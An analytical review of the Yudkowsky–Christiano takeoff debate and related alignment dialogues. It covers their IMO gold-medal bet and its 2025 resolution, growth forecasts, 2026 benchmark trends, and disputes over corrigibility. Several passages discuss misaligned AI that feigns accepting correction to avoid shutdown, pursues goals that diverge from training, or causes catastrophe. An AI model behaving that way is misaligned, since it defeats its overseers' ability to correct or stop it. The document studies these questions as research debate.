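Yudkowsky and Christiano made one formal bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was more likely than Christiano did, and he won when an AI reached that standard. Their larger forecasts about takeoff are unresolved, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly compatible with both.

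### Why there was so little to bet on

During their live debate in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that they wouldn't settle the question that day and should instead look for testable predictions about the next five years. This proved difficult because, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. The two forecasts look the same until that point.

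In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed three events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers of a certain level earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first either, and he expected the second only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

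That left economic growth. Christiano's proposed terms for a bet on it appear in another copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Four such years would enlarge the economy by at least 46%, so this condition is weaker than his four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would win once it became clear that this wouldn't happen, for instance if growth leapt to 50% after a year below 10%. Christiano called these terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

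Christiano had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction of his own. They found no clear disagreement of this kind that would be settled in time.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. It has two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and the score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year.

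Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms the following February. They predicted whether an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would be able to win gold at that contest under its time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated 16% as Yudkowsky's final figure. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, which he defined as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects.

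Alexander says the bet was on an AI winning "before 2025", which would exclude the 2025 contest. Christiano's post explicitly includes that contest, and the difference decided the bet because no AI won gold in the earlier years.

A second ambiguity concerned dates. Yudkowsky had predicted that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He chose this wording because the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, required developers to release their code before the contest, and he didn't want to lose because of that rule. Christiano meant a system that already existed when the contest took place. An AI completed in November 2025 and tested on that July's problems would have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Christiano said he would have given Yudkowsky's version about a 10% chance, and that it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on it.

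He explained this in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Before the 2025 contest, he also set out how he would judge the result. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but only complete solutions would count. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's grading of its own AI if the grades looked defensible.

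The same comment shows how uncertain Christiano's 8% had been. His first reaction in 2021 was that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He considered that first reaction a typical mistake people make about tasks in their own field, and said it had little to do with forecasting AI. But he didn't think that mistake explained everything, because AI's public progress in mathematics over the following four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

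### The results

AI systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, gold in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026.

| Contest | AI systems | Score out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | People translated the problems into formal language; some solutions took up to three days |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think; an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each | Ordinary language, within the contest's time limits |
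| 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | The companies announced the scores; Xiaohongshu says the organisers graded the solutions |

The 2024 result didn't count in Yudkowsky's favor under Christiano's terms, because Christiano had said that a silver medal wouldn't surprise him or change his views. The programs also took far longer than the students are allowed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that they solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others.

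In 2025 Google and OpenAI both used language models that could not search the internet or use other software. Each model solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which gave it exactly the score needed for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not arranged for the organisers to grade its model, so it asked three former medallists to mark each proof independently and agree on a score. Google's result alone was enough to settle the bet.

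The Manifold market would resolve in favour of gold if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that the market had resolved that way, "with Paul confirming". Christiano's 4% prediction fared better, because neither model solved problem 6.

A year later, AI systems could solve the hardest problems too. An Agence France-Presse report in HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) says the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42 at the July 2026 contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had tested four other models on the same problems and all four scored 42. Das tested the models privately, but if the results are correct, several developers reached this level at about the same time.

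### How much the bet should change anyone's mind

Christiano said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. This unit comes from comparing the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. He had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit. He had given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability that Yudkowsky had.

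Someone who had trusted the two men equally and treated the bet as a perfect test of their judgement would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a ratio of about 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, moved the advice about trust into a footnote, and said it would be reasonable not to update much. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose general picture of AI is better.

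Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure in that discussion. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two and invited him to state a higher probability in advance. Stating one would also have earned Christiano more credit if no AI won.

Both men had considered gold unlikely. By the same arithmetic, the result surprised Yudkowsky by 2.6 bits and Christiano by 3.6, where surprise is the logarithm of one divided by the probability each gave it. A commenter who had given 30% was surprised by only 1.7 bits, so he beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter said that most people working in deep learning would probably go higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. The bet is therefore stronger evidence that both men underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics than that either was right about takeoff.

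Christiano said that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, roughly what Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to 50%. That change would be right if he thought gold was 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He reasoned that gold would suggest progress depends more on how much engineering effort people happen to make and less on the smooth effects of enlarging models. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he said both changes would be smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

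He also listed what the bet couldn't test. There was almost no earlier trend in AI's Olympiad performance to extend, and few people had been investing in automated proof, so his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete did not apply. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods, so they would learn little about the nature of intelligence from the result.

### Was the gold medal a jump?

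The Manifold market stood at about 85% earlier in 2025 but had fallen to 45% shortly before that year's contest. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who announced the company's result, recalled that in 2021 his doctoral adviser had asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He had predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems, and thought other people's forecasts were too optimistic.

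Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the result shouldn't have surprised anyone who had looked closely at earlier models. In March 2025, no model did well at first on the American olympiad. But the article's author had noticed that even o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, seemed to have much of what it needed for many of the problems, and thought minor improvements could supply the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before the international contest, solved one of that contest's problems in the best of four attempts. It came fairly close on two others.

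If this is right, the models had a small overhang. Their understanding improved gradually, and then a modest change in training turned many nearly correct proofs into correct ones. Christiano can point to the gradual improvement and Yudkowsky to the sudden change in what the models could do.

The 2025 problems may also have been unusually easy. In the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a commenter cited an estimate that there had been only an 8% chance of problem 3 being so easy, and added that no IMO in the previous 20 years had five problems this easy. If so, a small difference in ability could decide whether an AI won gold. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out more generally that students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their team leader gave them more time, let them work together or submitted only their best answers. He concluded that people should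 be cautious about comparing AI systems with contestants, or with one another, unless the test conditions were set in advance.

The scores of 28, 35 and 42 rise by one fully solved problem a year, about as smooth an increase as a six-problem exam can show. This seems to support Christiano, who expects progress to become smoother as investment grows, though the improvement between 2024 and 2025 was larger than seven points suggests, because the 2024 programs needed people to translate the problems and took days to solve some of them. The contest can't show further progress because 42 is the maximum score.

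### What forecasters and readers thought

Alexander ends his review by naming the winner as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He bases this on two measures of opinion. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance that Christiano's doubling test would come out as he predicted, about four percentage points lower than before the debate. Rafael Harth asked readers to rate their views from 1 (strongly agree with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agree with Yudkowsky). Their median answer was 5 before they read the debate and 7 afterwards. Forecasters still favoured Christiano, but the debate seemed to have moved people toward Yudkowsky. Because the verdict rests on opinion, it is not evidence of what AI will do.

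The two results that Alexander calls similar share only their direction. Harth's readers began in the middle and finished on Yudkowsky's side, so only the Metaculus result supports Alexander's "Paul absolutely." The 69% on Metaculus was very close to Christiano's own view, since he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Harth's survey was also small, with 35 responses. The mean rose from 5.2 to about 6.1, less than the median did. The respondents had read a long technical log and then chosen to answer questions about it. One reader said that Yudkowsky had made many arguments in that log and Christiano almost none, because Christiano was mainly trying to find something to bet on. Another thought that people tend to move toward whatever they have just read. Alexander inferred that the debate had caused the fall on Metaculus, but a four-point change could have had other causes.

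The forecast has since moved further in Yudkowsky's direction. In April 2025 the estimate on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was 57%, with a range of 40% to 65%. It was still 57% that October, but the number of forecasters had risen only from 221 to 222, despite rapid progress in AI that year.

Metaculus plans to resolve the question in 2050, but the economic evidence may not settle it by then. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked whether any such doubling would occur before 2050, and forecasters gave this a 43% chance in October 2025. The remaining 57% includes both continued slow growth and Yudkowsky's disaster coming first. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict the disaster accurately, because nobody would survive to reward them.

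### The pace of progress in 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, also shows both a sudden change and a steady trend. One analysis found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later analysis, which Epoch reported in September 2026, found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace had roughly held for two years.

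This is mild evidence for Christiano. No single model gained several years' worth of progress at once, which would have counted against his view. The same evidence counts much less against Yudkowsky, who had said he expected most benchmark trends to continue for now.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more abrupt. The test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the foundation, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Under the foundation's standard conditions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Epoch's index would have risen by about seven points over those six months at its usual rate.

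The March score alone gave little warning of the September one, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people can't tell from smooth trends when particular abilities will arrive. But a percentage score can rise very quickly while the underlying ability improves steadily, as in the Go ratings example. The July result also shows an intermediate stage, though it lasted only weeks. And Christiano's method relies on extrapolating from a long record of partial success, which developers didn't have for ARC-AGI-3 because it was new.

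AI's contribution to AI research bears more directly on the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that research feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining, which in the reactor comparison means that the multiplication factor is still below one. Both men's views allow for this, but they differ over how quickly it will change. A single measurement below the threshold can't show which of them is right, but repeated measurements could. If the gain from each round of improvement rises slowly over several years, that will favour Christiano, but if it stays low and then passes the threshold within a few weeks, that will favour Yudkowsky, though people may have little time to act on the result.

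## Did the participants accept these readings?

The predictions have not settled the argument about takeoff, so the participants' own reactions are a better check on the readings. Yudkowsky and Ngo made detailed corrections to Shah's summary but did not change its structure. Christiano gave Alexander a figure that changed how Alexander described him. Ngo attributed the change in his own views to the difficulty of getting people to coordinate, which neither Shah nor Alexander had treated as central.

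### Corrections to Shah's draft

When Shah sent Yudkowsky and Ngo his draft on 6 November 2021, he remarked that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a blog post or a paper. Both men replied within three hours. The log of Shah and Yudkowsky includes the draft and their objections, and the Alignment Newsletter Podcast recorded the revised text. The main changes were these:

| Draft | Who objected | Published version |
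|---|---|---|
| Calls the argument Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky | Calls it his argument "in this dialogue" |
| Catastrophe will follow unless people find a way to constrain the AI's goals | Yudkowsky | Catastrophe is what to expect by default |
| Ngo thinks "narrow" AI might save the world | Ngo | Ngo thinks AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency might save the world |
| Ngo's safer planner aims at properties of its plans instead of outcomes in the world | Ngo | Its primary aim is plans with certain properties, which aren't only about outcomes |
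| Yudkowsky thinks shallow AI probably won't become good enough at alignment research | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky thinks AI good enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already |
| Yudkowsky thinks an AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky thinks the plan itself is risky |

The change about alignment research matters most, because the draft had given Yudkowsky a different argument. In the draft, he doubts that shallow systems can do alignment research. He told Shah that the work itself makes the AI dangerous, however the AI does it. If a language model that showed no sign of planning began to produce better alignment research than its developers, the argument in the draft would be wrong, but from the argument he gave Shah, he would conclude that the model was already dangerous.

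Shah used the word "plausible" in his summary because Yudkowsky had earlier called Ngo's idea one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. Shah acknowledged that Yudkowsky may only have meant that the idea was more likely than other miracles.

Yudkowsky also objected to the phrase about constraining goals, because it wasn't how he thought about the problem and it excluded large parts of the space of possible solutions. The next day he listed four kinds of safety measure as examples:

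- penalise the AI in training for having a large effect on the world;
- change its search procedure so that it doesn't search as hard as it could;
- train it on many simple, safe instructions and hope that it also follows dangerous ones safely;
- write code that notices when its internal activity goes outside the range seen in training.

The second and fourth don't work by choosing a goal, so Shah's original sentence would have left them out. Yudkowsky's correction made the summary more accurate, but he called all four ideas shallow and did not expect such ideas to save the world.

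Ngo mainly asked to remove the word "narrow". He was talking about every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general AI that only answers questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and no human can destroy the world alone. He suggested saying that Yudkowsky was concerned with the level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, while Ngo was concerned with what less general or less agentic systems can do. Shah also dropped "narrow" from his own opinion, and the published version refers to AI that is not yet frightening.

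The draft had also credited Ngo with the idea that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo rejected this because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

### What the corrections leave open

When Yudkowsky called the first of Ngo's summarised replies "just not plausible", Ngo asked whether he meant that the argument was bad or that Shah had described it badly. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the position itself, and that he wouldn't presume to judge whether Shah had summarised it well. Yudkowsky's comments therefore show only whether Shah described Yudkowsky correctly, so Shah's account of Ngo has to be checked against Ngo's own comments.

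Yudkowsky did not comment on the draft's steps about pivotal acts and about high-impact plans, and Ngo did not comment on his own suggestion to constrain an AI's reasoning. Because Shah had asked them to look for mistakes, their silence is some evidence that they found none there. Explicit approval would be stronger evidence, but the log contains no message from either man approving the revised text.

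Shah asked Yudkowsky how much the argument mattered to his overall view. An answer would have been especially useful to anyone looking for cruxes. Shah suggested some possible answers. It might be one of several independent arguments, so refuting it would make almost no difference. It might be the main argument, with some emphases chosen for Ngo, so refuting it would make a big difference. Or Yudkowsky might hardly think about it and have ended up discussing it by chance. Shah said that if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, he would just call it the argument from this particular dialogue.

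That is roughly what he published, and the log contains no answer to his question. If the first possibility is right, Yudkowsky could give up every step of the argument in the newsletter and stay almost as pessimistic. None of those steps would be a crux for him, even though Shah described them accurately.

A participant may also leave an argument unanswered because he agrees with it. Yudkowsky had argued in his debate with Ngo that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the method in which an AI learns what people want from their behaviour, only moves the dangerous planning to a less visible place, as most alignment proposals do. Ngo explained on 7 November, "I didn't engage much with this argument because I mostly agree with it." Someone reading only the earlier log could easily have taken his lack of response for disagreement.

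Ngo then criticised Shah's use of the same method. Shah had said that such an AI asks useful questions, acts cautiously while it is unsure what is good, and meanwhile takes actions that are good on any interpretation. Ngo replied that the same description fits AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, if "good" is replaced with "winning". AlphaStar sends out scouts, and while it is unsure how to win, it is careful and makes moves that are useful in any case. Ngo concluded that describing the uncertainty as about goals instead of facts changes nothing important, and Yudkowsky marked his agreement.

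Shah accepted that the two kinds of uncertainty are equivalent and said he had proved it in his own paper. He claimed only that a coherent planner can behave in these helpful ways. Yudkowsky and Ngo both accepted that, but for a while Shah had been arguing against both a pessimist, Yudkowsky, and a fellow optimist, Ngo. The newsletter's title divides the participants into "optimists" and "pessimists", but the optimists had different reasons for their optimism.

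### How well Shah could state the other side's view

Shah proposed that the crux was the difficulty of alignment. Soares wanted him to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts the statement. Soares said he would find the proposal more convincing if Shah could explain which problems worried Yudkowsky and why more transparent AI wouldn't solve them.

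Shah made his attempt later the same day. He described what would still be difficult, on Yudkowsky's view, if people had already decided to direct an AI to work out what humanity really wants. The main problem is getting the AI to care about that aim. Developers can't train on the aim directly, because nobody can write a program that computes it. Even if they could, the AI might learn to pursue something that matched the aim during training but differed from it in a new situation, such as designing molecular machines. Shah added that this is harder because nobody can read the details of a neural network, companies have strong reasons to race, people probably won't understand what is at stake, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to study the problem.

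Soares called Shah's account of the pessimistic view "Passable" but said it wasn't exhaustive. It left out, for example, his point that a failure on the first real attempt tends to kill everyone. This is the clearest endorsement of an outsider's account of that view in the Shah and Yudkowsky log, though it came from Soares rather than Yudkowsky. Shah had met only the first half of Soares's request, because he didn't explain why transparency wouldn't help. Soares didn't say whether he now accepted alignment difficulty as the crux.

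Shah's answer to Soares, the statement that passed, also differs in emphasis from the summary published in the newsletter. Two of the summary's four steps are largely about why a useful AI must plan, while the answer takes a powerful AI for granted and is almost entirely about giving it the right aim. This suggests that the argument with Ngo, on which Alexander also based his first review, gives a misleading impression of how MIRI sees the problem.

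Ngo and Yudkowsky then corrected another common misunderstanding, that Yudkowsky was claiming things were impossible. Ngo acknowledged making this mistake in their debate. He would say "oh so you think X is impossible", and Yudkowsky would reply that X was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard to do correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you.

### A supposed crux about corrigibility

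Shah came to the conversation believing that MIRI and Christiano used "corrigibility" for different concepts. He and his colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had given the two concepts separate names. In his account, MIRI meant a constraint imposed on an AI from outside, such as a modification that makes it accept being shut down, while Christiano meant a property of an AI built to behave well in certain ways, such as by learning what its user prefers and accepting corrections.

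Yudkowsky read Christiano's post on the subject and thought it used the word in much the same way he did, though he allowed that he might be projecting his own view onto it. Shah then concluded that everyone had meant the second concept all along, but he still suspected that they wanted it for different purposes, Yudkowsky to survive mistakes and others to find out what is good.

Soares wasn't yet convinced that they understood each other, so he offered three statements for Shah to check against his own understanding. First, a weak AI might accept a correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good, or because it is pursuing something else and doesn't want to risk being shut down. Second, CIRL isn't corrigible, for the reason Yudkowsky had already given Shah. Third, people have an intuitive idea of a helper that knows the project is delicate and lets its makers correct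 it even when it is sure they are wrong. Shah accepted the first two with minor quibbles and found the third rather vague.

Shah and Soares had similar trouble with a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility. Shah said its purpose was to check whether corrigibility could be compatible with coherently pursuing a goal. Soares rejected this description and, after Shah tried again, gave his own. He said MIRI's researchers had hoped to prove that the two only seemed to conflict, but had failed. Shah thought he had already said this. Soares replied that Shah's phrasing still felt foreign to him, and that he couldn't tell whether they differed only in style or whether he had failed to get something important across.

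Soares did identify a difference that might remain between MIRI and Christiano. Some people hope to build an AI that is corrigible at every level of its thinking. At each step it would consider what a person would do, or would want it to do, and it would never organise its thinking around a goal of its own. Soares thought people who share Christiano's outlook put more hope in this idea, while MIRI's researchers were more interested in reconciling corrigibility with coherent planning. He had little hope for the idea himself and wasn't sure he could state it to its supporters' satisfaction. He guessed Yudkowsky would answer that someone with enough mastery of minds could build such an AI, but that ordinary training on many kinds of task will teach an AI to organise its thinking around goals.

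This disagreement about alignment is more specific than anything in Alexander's account of the takeoff debate. But Christiano did not take part in the conversation, so it shows only how Soares, Shah and Yudkowsky understood him.

### Diagnoses that the other side rejected

Yudkowsky thought other people were optimistic because they described future AI so vaguely that their picture of it could change to suit the question. When asked how powerful "an AGI that just helps humans" is, the optimist imagines it handing over complete recipes for protein factories, but when asked how safe it is, the optimist imagines it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof. He thought anyone who had to describe one system in detail would see that it couldn't be both that powerful and that safe.

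Shah called the suspicion reasonable but said he had enough evidence to reject it in his own case. He had the same complaint about stories of doom. They describe in detail how a misaligned AI would design a pathogen but include much less about how people built the AI and why it was misaligned.

He also said an outsider might suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares have a "Murphy bias" and assume the worst will happen unless somebody has an ironclad argument for safety. He called this diagnosis uncharitable and said he didn't believe it. Yudkowsky replied that the optimists were the biased ones. He cited experiments in which people's expected case for a project was indistinguishable from their best case, and reality usually turned out worse than their worst case. He said founders and engineers normally learn this by failing, but nobody would survive the relevant failure in AI, so he tries to adopt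 the pessimism in advance. He aims to be pessimistic enough that pleasant surprises are as common as unpleasant ones.

Shah asked if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. He withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was the one that kills everyone. Soares then defended the optimists' reasoning. He suggested that they don't find it obvious that alignment is one of the things that go badly, since many things work out easily and people soon stop noticing them. He thought the participants would get further by arguing about particular scenarios. Jaan Tallinn, another participant, later agreed that doing so had led to more tangible progress.

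Near the end of the last chat, Shah proposed a version of this dispute that he could accept as a crux. Yudkowsky had been comparing optimists to alchemists who combine attractive properties without knowing what produces them. Shah asked instead whether people should trust arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms more or less than arguments about what its training selects for. He agreed that someone with perfect knowledge should rely on the mechanisms, but nobody has that knowledge, so the question is which of the available arguments is more reliable.

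Suppose developers reward an AI for honest answers. Someone arguing from selection would say that the AI will probably become honest, because honesty earns the reward. Someone arguing from mechanisms would ask what has to happen inside an AI that can answer hard questions, and might conclude that it needs goals of its own.

Yudkowsky replied that any consistent story about mechanisms will be less hopeful than one that freely combines desirable properties. The next day Shah added a note for readers that arguing from selection is not the same as freely combining properties, though he expected the two looked about the same to Yudkowsky. They left the subject there. Shah defended his reliance on selection again in the March 2022 question session, but selection isn't among the three reasons for optimism he had published in January.

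### Ngo's account of what he had been asking for

After the second log appeared, several readers concluded that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as evidence for a theory. The two discussed this in the comments, and Bensinger copied their exchange into the final log on 25 November. Soares did not take part in the exchange.

Yudkowsky thought Ngo had put two kinds of idea in the same category. He saw Newton's theory of gravity as a claim about the world, which led astronomers to discover Neptune, whereas probability theory is a tool for reasoning and shouldn't be expected to lead to such a discovery. He imagined someone who demanded proof that calculus was great mathematics, and wanted to see a valuable object it had produced, instead of asking Newton how he knew that his equations fitted the planets. He said Ngo should stop asking whether the abstract idea of consequentialism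 is powerful and instead ask how anyone knows that real AI systems will be close to it.

Ngo agreed to stop using the word "powerful", but said he first needed to ask whether the abstraction, which Yudkowsky had in his head and he did not, made sense at all. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that something followed from the theory of reflexivity, Soros's idea that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. Ngo worried that such a theory might be too loosely defined to predict anything reliably.

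Ngo said the best remedy would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction. That was difficult, so as a backup he had asked for impressive advance predictions. He chose these because he didn't think Soros could produce any. He compared the request to asking someone to bet, which helps to separate real predictions from explanations invented afterwards. Ngo denied Yudkowsky's suggestion that he was applying standards of praiseworthiness he had been brought up to respect, and asked Yudkowsky to assume he was "at least making a more interesting error than that".

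He also answered the comparison with calculus, saying that the way calculus applies to moving bodies is so clearly defined that there is little room for confusion. He placed evolutionary theory halfway between calculus and Newtonian gravity, since it is partly a new abstraction and partly a discovery about the world. He said people have to be careful with it because they can easily misapply it to something like the evolution of cultures.

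Ngo's reply supports the readers who saw a disagreement about method, but his account of it differs from theirs. He wanted new predictions because he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's concept was clear enough to support the conclusions drawn from it, and a sufficiently good explanation would have removed the need for them. He did not think that every good theory has to make new predictions before anyone believes it.

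### Christiano's correction to Alexander

In his Astral Codex Ten review of the takeoff debate, Alexander says that Christiano has taken over the "gradualist torch" from Robin Hanson. He adds that he learned only from talking to Christiano that Christiano is a gradualist only in relative terms, since he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The correction greatly changes how a reader should interpret later events. By the measure Christiano applied to the Olympiad bet, an event that someone gives a one-in-three chance surprises them by about 1.6 bits. He had given an AI gold medal by 2025 less than an 8% chance, so the medal surprised him by at least 3.6 bits. A fast takeoff would therefore surprise him much less than the gold medal did, even though many readers know him mainly for arguing against fast takeoff.

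The conversation doesn't show that Christiano approved the rest of the review, which combines his words with answers that Alexander supplies for him. The passages on chimpanzees and on mediocre self-improvement quote Christiano's essay. The argument that human and AI work jointly produce research is Alexander's guess, which he introduces by asking how Christiano would respond. Alexander also says that Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor confused him, and he replaces it with three assumptions that he believes shape Yudkowsky's position. He then invents two replies that Yudkowsky might make to the point about partial help with research, and rejects both.

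Alexander is open about all this, and at one point he writes, "I guess I'm missing this argument." But a reader of his account who finds Yudkowsky's replies on partial help weak has judged only Alexander's version of them.

For Alexander's earlier review, on the Ngo debate, the most relevant evidence is what Yudkowsky and Ngo told Shah two months before it appeared. Alexander built the review on a contrast between agents and tools, and his examples of tools were narrow systems. Neither man was commenting on Alexander, but each had already objected to one half of this contrast as a description of his own view. Shah's draft had Yudkowsky saying that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted the goal it served. Yudkowsky said he would never put his opinion that way and that, if someone got stuck on the word "agent", he would try to talk without it. Ngo did not want Shah to call his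 systems narrow.

### What moved Ngo, and what the debates left out

In a closing note dated 12 November, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly through arguments about how hard it is for people to coordinate. He did not find Yudkowsky's basic intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but didn't think they were compelling enough "to do as much work as Eliezer argues they do". He also thought that different attitudes toward high-level abstractions had held him and Yudkowsky back, as they had Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008.

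This confirms Soares's suggestion during the second debate that method was an important source of disagreement. Ngo had already pointed to coordination in his document of 25 September, but Shah's summary mentions it only in a bracketed fifth point, correctly adding that the debate didn't discuss it much. A faithful summary of a debate can therefore give little space to what mattered most to one participant.

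Yudkowsky's later writing supports the readers who treated pivotal acts as central. In *AGI Ruin*, where he wasn't answering Ngo, he repeats his claim that no weak pivotal act exists, so the claim can't have been only a response to where Ngo was stuck.

Shah's later statements fit what he said in the chats better than what he published. In the March question session, he named as the crux whether AI can be aligned with modest resources, which is closer to his answer of 7 November than to the one in the January newsletter.

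The dialogues barely discuss Christiano's plans for aligning AI, such as iterated amplification, in which people and copies of a weaker AI help train a stronger one. His conversations with Yudkowsky were about takeoff, and so is Alexander's review of them. In the last log, Yudkowsky says he has never got Christiano to describe such schemes as concretely as Shah had just described debate between two copies of an AI. He expects "Paul-style schemes" to fail at the distillation step, when developers train a single faster AI to reproduce what the slower group can do. But he thinks systems trained only on text would fail before reaching that step.

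Yudkowsky didn't explain why distillation would fail, and Christiano wasn't there to ask him. Shah noticed a similar gap in a separate chat log that Bensinger had recommended, where someone raised iterated amplification but the discussion was very brief. Christiano had said that his worries about alignment were almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff, so readers might have learned more about why he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky from an argument about whether his method works.
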